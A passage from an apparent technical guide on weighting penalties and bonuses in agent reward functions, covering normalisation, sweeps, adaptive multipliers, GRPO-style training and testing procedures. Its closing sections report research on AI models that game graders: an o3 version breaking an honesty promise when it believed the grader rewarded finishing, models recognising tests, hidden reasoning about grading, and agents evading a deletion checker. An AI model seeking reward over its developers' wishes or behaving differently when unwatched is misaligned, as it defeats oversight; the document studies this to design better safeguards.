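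- If they are not, the bonuses make violations more attractive. Suppose an agent can pass the last few checks only by breaking every constraint. It loses 0.20 but gains 0.15 in bonuses, so it comes out ahead if those checks make up more than 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6 per cent, of the total.

Such rates may be acceptable in a synthetic environment, where a broken constraint harms nobody, but a designer who copied the formula for an agent with access to real bookings would be accepting the same rates.

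### Why good weights are hard to find

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a weight has no meaning on its own. It relates quantities that may have different units, so it has no obvious starting value, and a value that suits one model or task may fail on another.

Changing a weight also has uneven effects, because behaviour changes only at switching weights. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) uses a small game in which a submarine looks for treasure. Its best options are to collect treasure worth 1 in three moves, 26.25 in five or 100 in seven. If the objective subtracts w for each move, the submarine goes for the largest treasure when w is below 24.75 and the smallest when w is above it. No weight makes it choose the middle one. Raising w from 1 to 24 therefore changes nothing, but going from 24 to 25 cuts the treasure collected by 99 per cent.

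Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, show how much the best weight can vary between tasks. They tried several weights for a random network distillation bonus in a selection of Atari games, and no single weight helped in every game. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the game's own reward substantially improved scores in *James Bond* but lowered them in *Yars' Revenge*. A designer could not have predicted the best weight from how hard a game was to explore, since a large bonus worked better than a small one in *James Bond*, which counts as easy. The best weight can also change during training, because an agent may need to explore until it finds a source of reward and then concentrate on collecting it.

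When an objective has several weights, the right value for one depends on the others. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm with 26 muscles to press buttons, point at targets and follow a moving sphere. The reward was a weighted bonus for success, minus weighted penalties for distance from the target and for muscular effort. With some measures of effort, lowering the distance weight caused the same kind of failure as raising the effort weight. The right bonus weight also depended on how often the agent could earn the bonus. A weight of 8 worked well for pressing buttons, where each press earned the bonus once, but was too high for following the sphere, where the agent could earn the bonus at every step.

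In the same experiments, when there was no effort penalty, the agent pressed the right button every time at every bonus weight tested between 0.5 and 100, although training took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. The distance weight also made little difference. Selder and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to find one exact combination. That seems right for terms that favour the same behaviour, as distance and success do here, but weights for penalties that oppose the task need to be chosen more carefully.

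### Writing down acceptable exchanges

A designer can start by judging a few specific trades. Each trade that the agent should refuse sets a minimum for the weight, and each one that it may accept sets a maximum. Suppose the designer of the disk agent makes three judgements about irreversibility:

- The agent should not delete files with an irreversibility of 0.8 to gain 0.2 in task value, so i must be above 0.25.
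- It may overwrite a log with an irreversibility of 0.1 to gain 0.05, so i must be below 0.5.
- It must never destroy customer records, with an irreversibility of 1, even to gain the maximum task value of 1, so i must be above 1.

No weight satisfies all three judgements. The designer can handle the customer records with a constraint, which leaves a weight between 0.25 and 0.5 for everything else. But with the other weights as before, the disk agent switches from deleting old files to archiving them at 0.34, which is inside that range. The judgements so far therefore don't determine which it will do, and the designer has to decide that case directly.

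This takes an hour or two, requires no training, and exposes contradictions early. But people find it hard to put numbers on hypothetical trades, as Roijers and colleagues noted. A trained agent also may not act on the chosen weights, partly because of how the training method combines the terms.

### Normalising the terms

Normalising means dividing each term by its standard deviation, which measures how much the term typically varies between runs. This removes the units and gives the designer a starting point, because with a weight of 1, an increase of one standard deviation in a penalty cancels an increase of one standard deviation in task value.

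The result can still be absurd when one term varies very little, because each unit of it then counts for a lot. If task value typically varies by 0.3 and cost by 2 cents, equal weights make each cent worth 0.15 of task value, so an agent would give up 15 per cent of a perfect result to save a cent.

Normalisation also handles rare harms badly, because the weight of each failure depends on how often failures occur. If 10 per cent of runs end in failure, the standard deviation is 0.30, so after division each failure counts as 3.3. If only 0.1 per cent do, the standard deviation is 0.032 and each failure counts as 32. When training software keeps recalculating the standard deviation from recent runs, each failure counts for less as the agent fails more often. A designer can avoid this by calculating the standard deviation once, from a fixed set of runs, but if that set contains no failures,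 the standard deviation is zero and the division is impossible. Serious harms need a weight based on a stated exchange, or a limit.

Normalising ordinary rewards often helps. When Chen and colleagues normalised the points in Atari games before adding the exploration bonus, agents did better than with the original method, especially in games where the bonus had previously hurt performance overall.

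### Sweeping a range of values

In a sweep, the designer trains an agent at each of several weights and compares the results. Ramirez and colleagues show how much training this can take, using a neural network that had to work with at least half of its parameters set to zero. They began with one penalty weight that left 25 per cent of the parameters in use and another that left 85 per cent, then repeatedly tried a value in between. It took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of the target.

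A sweep can also miss the target. In another experiment, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights over six orders of magnitude. The average stayed near 50 per cent with the 14 smallest weights, reaching only 54 per cent at a weight of 1, and rose to 75 per cent or more with the six largest. Of the weights that met the requirement, the one closest to the target gave 74 per cent accuracy, although 84 per cent was possible at the target itself. They acknowledge that a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable weight. A sensible sweep therefore starts with widely spaced values and adds more where the behaviour changes. Adding values won't help if the behaviour jumps, as it does in the submarine game.

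Each added weight multiplies the number of runs in a sweep. Trying five values for each of four weights takes 5⁴ = 625 runs. Selder and colleagues trained just over 500 policies and report that training one could take 12 to 72 hours. Even at 12 hours each, 625 runs would take 7,500 hours of computing. A sweep also trains some agents with penalties that are too low, so it should take place in a simulator or on copies of real systems.

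Sweeping the weights takes much less computation for a controller, because the designer can record the estimated terms for each available action once, then recalculate the scores under thousands of weights without running the agent again. This shows which choices change and at what weight, but not what would have happened after the new choices.

### Showing people finished policies

A designer can train policies with different trade-offs and let people choose among them, instead of asking people for weights. Nguyen notes that a small change in someone's stated preferences can produce a very different policy, so a person who supplies only numbers may get a policy they don't want. Comparing the policies also shows people how much of one objective they would have to give up for another.

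The drawback is that this takes a lot of training. In the submarine game, one agent that learned the three best routes in turn needed about 150,000 steps. Three agents learning in parallel needed about 50,000 steps each, which takes less time but no less computation. With more objectives, the number of policies needed to represent the possible trade-offs grows quickly.

One way to avoid training a separate policy for each set of weights is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, as Ambadkar and colleagues did. A user can then change the weights and watch the behaviour change without retraining. The single policy used up to 99 per cent fewer parameters than a collection of separate policies. Ambadkar and colleagues penalised it for behaving alike under different weights, because otherwise it could settle into the same average behaviour whatever the weights.

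A few demonstrations will seldom reveal a rare harm, so each policy should come with measured rates of harm and the number of runs used to measure them. The rates should also be in terms people understand, such as files lost per month.

### Penalties that stop the agent acting

If a penalty is too heavy, the best policy may be to do nothing. Selder and colleagues rewarded the simulated arm for pressing buttons and penalised effort. Without a distance term to guide it, the arm didn't move. Even with the distance term, effort weights above 10 caused failure under three of the four measures of effort. Most of these agents couldn't do the task at all, and some could press only the nearest button. Li and Shi's command-line agents failed for a similar reason when the researchers trained them on penalties alone.

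A penalty that suits a skilled agent can teach a beginner to do nothing. Suppose success earns 1 and each attempt carries an effort penalty of 0.3. A skilled agent that always succeeds earns 0.7 per attempt. A beginner that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts averages 0.05 − 0.3 = −0.25, so training teaches it to stay still, and it never becomes skilled. Selder and colleagues recommend training without an effort penalty first and adding one only if the movements are unstable. When the penalty is for real harm, that order is safe only if the agent learns somewhere it can't do damage.

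Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered the same problem for very powerful AI systems. They proposed the objective

U = u − mR

where u measures success at the task, R penalises the system's impact on the world and m is the weight. They require u to have an upper bound that the system can approach without much difficulty, while R has none. Otherwise, a large enough gain in u could justify any amount of impact.

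Bounding the task value u makes the impact weight m act something like a limit on impact. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, doing nothing scores 0 and m is 0.1. No plan with an impact above 10 can then beat doing nothing, because its penalty would exceed the largest possible u. If the system can reach u = 0.99 with little impact, it can gain only 0.01 more, which justifies at most 0.1 more units of impact. If u were unbounded, a plan worth 1,000 would justify an impact of almost 10,000.

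The argument depends on R being able to grow. One measure Armstrong and Levinstein suggest is the largest change the system causes in the probability of any possible state of the world, and this can't exceed 1. With that measure, m has to be larger than the maximum of u. Otherwise the system could accept the greatest possible penalty and still gain overall.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe calibrating m by starting with a value so large that the system does nothing, then lowering it gradually until the system does something useful. They don't consider this procedure especially safe, because nobody knows how large the steps should be. The system might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous on the next one.

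For example, suppose a modest plan has u = 0.52 and R = 10, and a drastic plan has u = 1 and R = 20. The system does nothing if m is above 0.052, follows the modest plan if m is between 0.048 and 0.052, and follows the drastic plan if m is below 0.048. A designer who starts at m = 1 and keeps halving it will go from 0.0625, where the system does nothing, to 0.031, where it follows the drastic plan. Smaller steps would help here, but in other cases there may be no safe range. If people notice that the system has acted, their reaction could have a large impact, so every useful action might incur a heavy penalty.

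Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty, for instance by not counting the content of a message the system sends. The weight can then stay high without preventing useful work. But the penalty no longer restricts what the message says, and they warn that the message could still be very dangerous.

### Adjusting a weight during training

If the designer knows how much harm is acceptable but not which weight will achieve it, the training software can search for the weight. It treats the penalty weight as a multiplier that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it:

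new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + η × (measured harm − limit))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier changes. After each update, the agent trains for a while on task value minus the multiplier times harm, and then the software measures the harm again.

Here is an invented run with a limit of 0.10, a step size of 5 and a multiplier that starts at 0:

| Round | Measured harm | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
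|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = +1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 5 × (0.16 − 0.10) = +0.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 5 × (0.08 − 0.10) = −0.1 | 1.2 |

The penalty weight on harm starts at 0, so the agent ignores harm at first. The weight rises until harm falls below the limit, then drops slightly to allow more task value. If this works, harm settles at the limit. Rajput and Vogelstein relied on the same idea for their coding model's question budgets. A fixed penalty is the special case in which η is 0.

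The designer still has to choose the step size, but this is usually easier than choosing a weight. In the classifier experiment, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 numbers as penalty weights and then as step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes reached the 70 per cent target, and the five smallest failed only because the multiplier grew too slowly. Adjusting the multiplier made each run about 5 per cent slower in that experiment and less than 2 per cent slower in the one that set parameters to zero. One run with an adjusted multiplier therefore takes much less computing time than seven runs with fixed weights.

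Both experiments trained a network on fixed data. An agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, so the experiments are weaker evidence about agents. Ramirez and colleagues concede other weaknesses. Training usually estimates harm from small batches, which makes the multiplier fluctuate. Training can also oscillate or diverge, and the methods that damp these swings add more settings. As with any constraint, the limit may not hold in new situations, but a fixed penalty is no better.

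In the example, a step size of 50 can make the multiplier oscillate if any value above 4 stops the agent from acting. The first update sets the multiplier to 10, so the agent stops and harm falls to 0. The next two updates lower the multiplier to 5 and then to 0, the agent can return to its original behaviour, and the cycle starts again. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that the agent can't meet the limit at all.

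A multiplier is also a poor safeguard while the agent is still learning. In the table, harm exceeds the limit in both of the first two rounds because the multiplier rises only after the harm has happened. The multiplier controls the average harm in a batch, so many harmless runs can mask one disastrous one. It works especially badly for rare harms. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, about 95 per cent of batches of 500 will contain no cases of it, and after each of those the multiplier will fall or stay at zero.

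### Adjusting an exploration bonus

Chen and colleagues applied the same principle to exploration in 2022. Their method, EIPO, trains two policies at once, one for the game's points alone and the other for points plus a novelty bonus. It requires the policy with the bonus to earn as many points as the policy without it. The reward for the policy with the bonus is

(1 + α) × points + bonus

where α is a multiplier. If that policy earns fewer points than the other, α rises and the bonus matters less. At α = 1 the bonus has half the influence it had at α = 0, and at α = 3 it has a quarter. If the policy with the bonus earns more points, α falls.

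In a simple maze with distracting objects along one corridor, α fell for about the first half-million steps, while the agent was looking for the goal, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found it. In most Atari games α rose during training. In a few it fell, including *Carnival*, where the agent's score jumped near the end as the bonus regained influence. A schedule that always reduces the bonus would not have restored that influence.

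In their main test, on 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues measured how often one method outscored another, with 0.5 meaning neither had an advantage. Agents with a fixed bonus weight scored 0.49 against agents trained on points alone, so the bonus hurt about as often as it helped. EIPO scored 0.65 against the same baseline and 0.59 against a bonus that shrank on a fixed schedule. In a smaller set of games, EIPO outperformed a fixed bonus even when the researchers tuned the weight separately for each game.

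The improvement came mostly from games where a fixed bonus distracted the agent. In games where the bonus was already useful, EIPO's average score was only 2 per cent higher than the best fixed-weight version's, well within the margin of error. Its gains were also less consistent with a different kind of bonus, perhaps because the starting value of α and its step size needed adjusting too. Punjwani and Goldblum's separate explorer, from 2026, instead removes the need to find a bonus weight that suits the final model.

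### Several rewards in language-model training

Language-model training can change the exchange rates that a designer has chosen. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common way of comparing several attempts at the same task. It turns each attempt's total reward into an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt:

advantage = (total reward − group average) / group standard deviation

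Yu and colleagues used this method with groups of eight attempts.

GRPO adds the rewards together before dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the reward that varies most within the group dominates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves that when the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training therefore almost ignores the less variable reward.

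A term's influence therefore depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. For example, if the share of checks passed has a standard deviation of 0.3 within a group and the share of constraints broken has a standard deviation of 0.05, the *CrossEnv* weights give weighted spreads of 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.255 and 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. The task checks then have about 25 times as much influence as the constraints, although their weight is only about four times as large.

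Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, the average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and it eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. A judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 36 per cent of cases.

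Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately and add the results. Both scores then rose slightly, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, and the judge preferred the trained model in 69 per cent of cases.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with normalising the total. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a task with two requirements. If one attempt meets neither requirement and the other meets one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the first still meets neither but the other meets both, the advantages are the same, so training reinforces meeting both requirements no more strongly than meeting one. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. GDPO does this, then normalises again across the batch to keep the size of the updates stable.

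In tests of tool use, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with GDPO reached 32.8 per cent accuracy and used the correct format in 80.7 per cent of cases, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. When the division by the standard deviation was left out, the model never learned the format. Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. By June 2026, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) had described its use for a search agent, and *APE* (2026) for a system that improves prompts for image generators.

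Even when rewards are normalised separately, lowering an objective's weight may have little effect if that objective is much easier to meet than the others. Liu and colleagues trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, which is much easier to achieve. One model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. With a larger model, they tried to shift the balance towards accuracy by reducing the length weight. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The weight had a clear effect only at 0.25.

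It worked better to give the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows the larger model's results on AIME:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

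Only the last combination made the model more accurate than it was before training. Changing the length weight also had a steadier effect once the reward depended on correctness. GDPO was not always better than GRPO, which gave this model slightly higher accuracy on two of the five maths tests when length was always rewarded.

Both remedies need care when one of the terms measures harm. Ichihara and colleagues count it as an advantage that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change how their method ranks attempts. But the method normalises each group of attempts separately. If one attempt in a group loses a file worth 1, and one attempt in another group loses a database worth 1,000, both get the same penalty from the harm term. Separate normalisation can also exaggerate trivial differences, such as random variation in a judge's ratings. For harms that differ greatly in severity, dividing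 by a fixed number is better because a loss of 1,000 still counts a thousand times as much as a loss of 1.

Making one reward depend on another works better for bonuses than for penalties. If an agent incurs the harm penalty only when it completes the task, a failed attempt that destroys data receives no penalty. The designer should instead withhold the task reward from any attempt that exceeds the harm limit, and apply the harm penalty whether or not the attempt succeeds.

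## Testing the finished objective and the agent trained on it

The total score is a poor measure of a finished agent, because it can rise while the term that matters most gets worse. Suppose a new version of the disk agent raises average task value from 0.70 to 0.80 and average irreversibility from 0.02 to 0.10. With the irreversibility weight i at 0.5 and the other terms unchanged, the score goes up by 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.06, although the agent now does five times as much permanent damage. Nor can you detect a badly chosen weight from the total, because the total is calculated with that weight.

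### A controller that raised task scores and critical errors

SURE-Act, which Liu and colleagues presented in October 2026, is a controller that decides whether an agent should ask, search or act. They set both the weight on interaction cost and the weight on critical errors, η, to 1, so one critical error (an unauthorised irreversible action) cancels one completed task. The 3,115 outcomes in the training data came from ToolSandbox, a public test environment for agents that use tools over several turns. The table compares the same agents with and without the controller.

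| Tasks and underlying model | Task score | Critical errors | Task score if the controller never steps aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tasks, Qwen3-8B | +0.034 | +0.022 | −0.071 |
| Unseen tasks, Qwen3-8B | +0.022 | +0.004 | −0.191 |
| Unseen tasks, Qwen3-4B | +0.058 | +0.012 | −0.162 |
| Unseen tasks, Qwen3-14B | +0.025 | Not reported | Not reported |

The task score, taken from ToolSandbox, measures progress through the task and drops to zero if the run includes a critical error. On the development tasks, progress rose by 0.056, but critical errors offset 0.022 of that, leaving a gain of 0.034. Leaving interaction cost aside, anyone who thinks a critical error is worse than losing about 2.6 tasks' worth of progress (0.0564 / 0.0220) should prefer the agent without the controller. On unseen tasks with the same model, the threshold is about 6.8 tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge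 that their result concerns competence, not safety.

Even the gains in task score are uncertain. When the researchers resampled whole families of related tasks, the 95 per cent intervals for the first three rows all included zero.

The last column shows the harm from constant intervention. SURE-Act normally steps aside after three identical proposals in a row. Without this rule, it overrode the agent at 93 per cent of decision points on the development tasks, up from 23 per cent with it, and the agent did worse than with no controller. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of identical proposals required before the controller stepped aside. On unseen tasks, the gain was 0.036 with two, 0.023 with three, 0.004 with four and −0.007 with five.

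### Why the critical errors may have risen

The risk weight, η, may have been too low. Halving or doubling it changed the usefulness of the controller's choices by less than the margin of error, probably because the risk term differs little between kinds of action. In the training data, critical errors followed 4.3 per cent of forced questions, 4.8 per cent of searches, 3.4 per cent of reversible changes and 3.7 per cent of irreversible ones. The largest gap is 1.4 percentage points, so at a weight of 1 the term separates the kinds of action by at most 0.014 on average, though it could still matter a great deal at particular decision points. The researchers tested the changed weights only on recorded decisions, and nobody has reported how many critical errors whole runs would contain with η at 5 or 10.

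A higher weight would help only if the controller can tell which action is likely to cause a critical error. Those percentages imply about 130 critical errors in the whole dataset, with roughly 80 available for training. On unseen tasks, the controller identified the best action no better than chance. In all 53 development cases where a search was best and the controller got it wrong, it chose a reversible change instead. If its risk estimates are as poor as its choices of action, multiplying them by ten would mostly amplify their errors.

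The labels are another possible cause. They don't capture the combined effect of several overrides, and they are unstable. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, changing only the random seed, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with one run per action, the ranking part of the training can favour the action that wins more often over the one that is better on average. Suppose a shortcut gains 0.1 in 89 per cent of cases and loses 0.9 in the other 11 per cent. Its average is 0.89 × 0.1 − 0.11 × 0.9 = −0.01, so the agent should avoid it, but training would rank it first. Critical errors are rare, large losses of this kind. It is not known whether this flaw caused any of the extra errors.

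A less worrying explanation could be that an agent that gets further with its tasks has more chances to do something irreversible, so the error rate per irreversible action may not have changed. This fits the test results, in which every controller that lowered the task score also reduced critical errors. The most informative figure to add would be the error rate per irreversible action, along with results for whole runs at several values of η.

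### A test procedure

A designer should report every term separately, in its own units, alongside the total. For the disk agent, the terms are space freed, money spent, files permanently lost and failed commands, each reported with the number of runs and the worst result from a single run. The designer should also compare the new agent with the old one, an agent that does nothing, and a simple rule. Liu and colleagues compared SURE-Act with a rule that intervened about as often but always with the same kind of action. The rule raised the task score by 0.008 and SURE-Act raised it by 0.028, but the difference was within the margin of error. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish that estimating the weighted score was better than using the much simpler rule.

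Running the old agent twice also helps, because it shows how much results vary by chance. The two runs of Liu and colleagues' unmodified agent differed by 0.007, a fifth of the main gain. Measuring harm rates takes far more runs than measuring task scores. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in critical errors from 4 to 6 per cent, a designer needs about 1,900 independent runs of each version. Designers should fix the acceptable rate for each harm before they see the results, because a large gain in task value can make even a large rise in harm look tolerable.

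The next step is to write down what removing each term should do, then remove the terms one at a time. Taking out the irreversibility term should make the disk agent delete more files. If nothing changes, the term is too small to matter or another term already has the same effect. If deletions fall, the irreversibility measure is faulty. A test like this showed that the uncertainty term in the question-answering controller was discouraging further steps when it was meant to encourage them. For a trained agent, each removal requires another training run, but for a controller, a designer can first rescore recorded choices without each term and then run only the versions that choose differently.

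Then the designer can halve and double each weight. If behaviour changes sharply, the weight is close to a switching weight and needs a better justification. If behaviour doesn't change, the objective may be robust or the term may be inert. Raising the weight a hundredfold distinguishes the two, because an inert term still has no effect, while a working penalty eventually stops the agent from acting. The designer should also test the term's definition. In SURE-Act, halving or doubling the cost weight made no measurable difference, but a more expensive price list for the different interactions lowered the usefulness of the controller's choices by 0.021.

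The last step is to add hazards that were absent from training. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing in a sequence of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, and using extreme inputs, as when a bank stress-tests trading software. Pairs of cases that differ in a single fact are especially revealing. Liu and colleagues wrote 24 pairs in which a missing fact was either in the environment, where the agent could look it up, or known only to the user. SURE-Act preferred looking to asking in both versions of all 24, so it got none of the pairs right. For the disk agent, a designer could make two copies of a folder and back up only one of them. If the agent treats both copies alike, it is not responding to reversibility, even if its average score is high.

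Some of these hazards should cause damage that the objective doesn't measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces little waste, nearly all of it toxic. Changing the weight on the penalty doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the toxic reaction in place. Only a separate measurement of toxicity would reveal the problem. For a software agent, the equivalent is to compare the whole system before and after a run and have a person read the differences.

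A strange result can also come from the grader. When Liu and colleagues trained controllers for a second environment, τ²-bench, the controllers chose to hand the task to a human at all 6,771 decisions. To save computing time, the researchers had stopped each simulated run after a fixed number of turns, and the environment gives zero to any run that doesn't end by itself. Handing over was the only action that ended the run, so only it could score above zero. The researchers concluded that the test gave no information about the controller.

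| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing or asks permission for everything | A penalty is larger than anything the agent can yet earn; the measure counts harmless changes; every useful action breaks a limit | Score a good run by hand and see which term takes it below zero |
| The agent keeps returning to a hazard | The exploration bonus stays high there; the agent underestimates the danger | Plot the bonus and the estimated risk for each visit; set b to 0; count failures during training as well as afterwards |
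| One term improves while the others stall | The term is easy to earn without doing the task; it varies most and so dominates training | Read the highest-scoring runs; cap or remove the term; compare weight × spread across terms |
| Damage appears that the score didn't register | No term measures it; the detector misses it; it happens after scoring ends | Compare the whole system before and after; plant hazards whose damage is known; keep watching after the task ends |

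### Public test environments

Most public environments for testing side effects and safe exploration are simple simulated worlds. AI Safety Gridworlds, which DeepMind researchers released in 2017, gives the agent a visible reward and keeps a hidden record of whether it also behaved safely. In one of its worlds, the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner, and the standard learning agents in the original tests did so. SafeLife, the game of growing and dying cells, is much larger, and the attainable utility penalty prevented only part of the damage there. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and touching a hazard counts as a cost, separate from the task reward. Ordinary agents learned the tasks but ignored the hazards, while agents with an adjustable multiplier stayed close to the cost limit and earned less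 reward.

These worlds are good for finding out what a penalty encourages, because a designer can see every state and often calculate the best policy. They are poor tests of a language-model agent, which acts through tools and already knows a lot about the world.

For such agents, ToolSandbox is closer to what the five-term objective needs, because it tracks changes to the environment and records critical errors as well as progress. In Liu and colleagues' data, the overall critical-error rate was about 4 per cent. One action in each run was forced, and small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, chose the others. τ²-bench tests agents that have to coordinate with a user in a shared environment, such as an airline's booking system or a shop's order system. Neither benchmark includes the hazards specific to a designer's own system, so their results can only supplement a test on copies of that system.

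### Caution or avoidance of the penalty

All these tests measure how an agent behaves while someone is scoring it. A trained agent could pass them because it avoids permanent damage, or because it has learned what its grader penalises. These two kinds of agent would earn the same reward in training but could behave differently wherever the grader was absent or mistaken.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such agents apart. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they further train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers want the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse this. If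 each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

The test works only if the grader and the developers want different things. In early trials, the documents described only one authority, and models inferred that the others would want the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please the user. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

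They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
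|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the two rates. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that Højmark and colleagues use because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. Later versions also sided more with the grader on pure coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on average over 14 tests. Their choices changed little when other authorities, such as users and developers, conflicted. A separate model trained to cheat on coding tests followed the grader far more than the original did, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

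Training with a penalty may teach an agent only what the grader detects. Suppose a rule checker lowers the reward whenever it detects a common command for deleting files. An agent that has learned only to avoid detection may still overwrite the files, which the checker doesn't look for, whereas one that has learned to avoid permanent loss won't. Raising the irreversibility weight doesn't favour one agent over the other, because neither ever incurs the penalty in training. Højmark and colleagues worry more generally that training against bad behaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what gets rewarded in particular settings.

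### What training selects for

Penalties change behaviour, and the size of the change can be predictable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts it with an equation from population genetics. If a behaviour earns g standard deviations more reward than the alternatives within a group of attempts, its log-odds change by about k × g with each batch of training, where k is a constant of the training method. Suppose an agent deletes files needlessly in 5 per cent of attempts, and a penalty makes k × g equal to −0.01. After 100 batches, the log-odds have fallen by 1 and the rate is about 1.9 per cent. With k fitted to a single run, the equation accurately predicted how far changes to the reward reduced misbehaviour in other runs.

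The same equation shows the limits of a penalty. Two motives that produce the same actions earn the same reward, so g between them is zero and training doesn't change their relative frequency. For a behaviour that the agent never tries in training, g is undefined. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives, which training can reward or penalise only if the agent explores them.

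Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a more general framework. It breaks down the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, so that researchers can measure them instead of relying on verbal arguments. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

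A simplified calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose 1,000 batches are divided equally among ten environments, and a useful trait gains 0.01 in log-odds in each batch where it helps. A habit that helps in one environment gains 1 in total. A strategy of working out what the grader rewards helps in all ten and gains 10, so it can overtake the habit even if it starts much rarer. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of the same process, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if the environments are varied enough.

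Variety in the training environments should also favour real caution, because avoiding permanent damage is useful wherever the reward penalises such damage correctly. Reward-seeking has an advantage over caution only where the reward is wrong, for example where the checker misses a loss or penalises a harmless action. Errors in the irreversibility measure may therefore matter more than its weight. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

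### What this leaves open for penalties

Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues show that penalties fail to produce cautious agents. The o3 run had no safety training, so it can't show what a well-designed penalty would have done. The promise test measured honesty, not irreversible damage, and the researchers limit their claims to the coding environments they tested. Their definition also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pleases graders to protect some other goal. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version of o3 break promises much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

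The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the method did not show the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Tests on more models would be needed to tell whether the difference comes from the amount of training, the kind of tasks or something else.

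A designer with access to the model's weights could adapt the method to test caution. They would train one copy of the disk agent on documents saying that its grader penalises permanent deletion and its users don't mind it, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy archives files and the second deletes them, the agent's caution depends on the grader's preference rather than the users'. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is easier but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such a prompt as a test and chose what they thought the evaluator wanted.

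Reading the agent's reasoning can also miss the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it. A designer should therefore also test how the agent acts when it appears not to be graded. The disk agent could work on a realistic copy with the usual checker visibly switched off, while a hidden record logs every lost file. If the agent loses more files than it does with the checker on, its good record in training depended on the checker.
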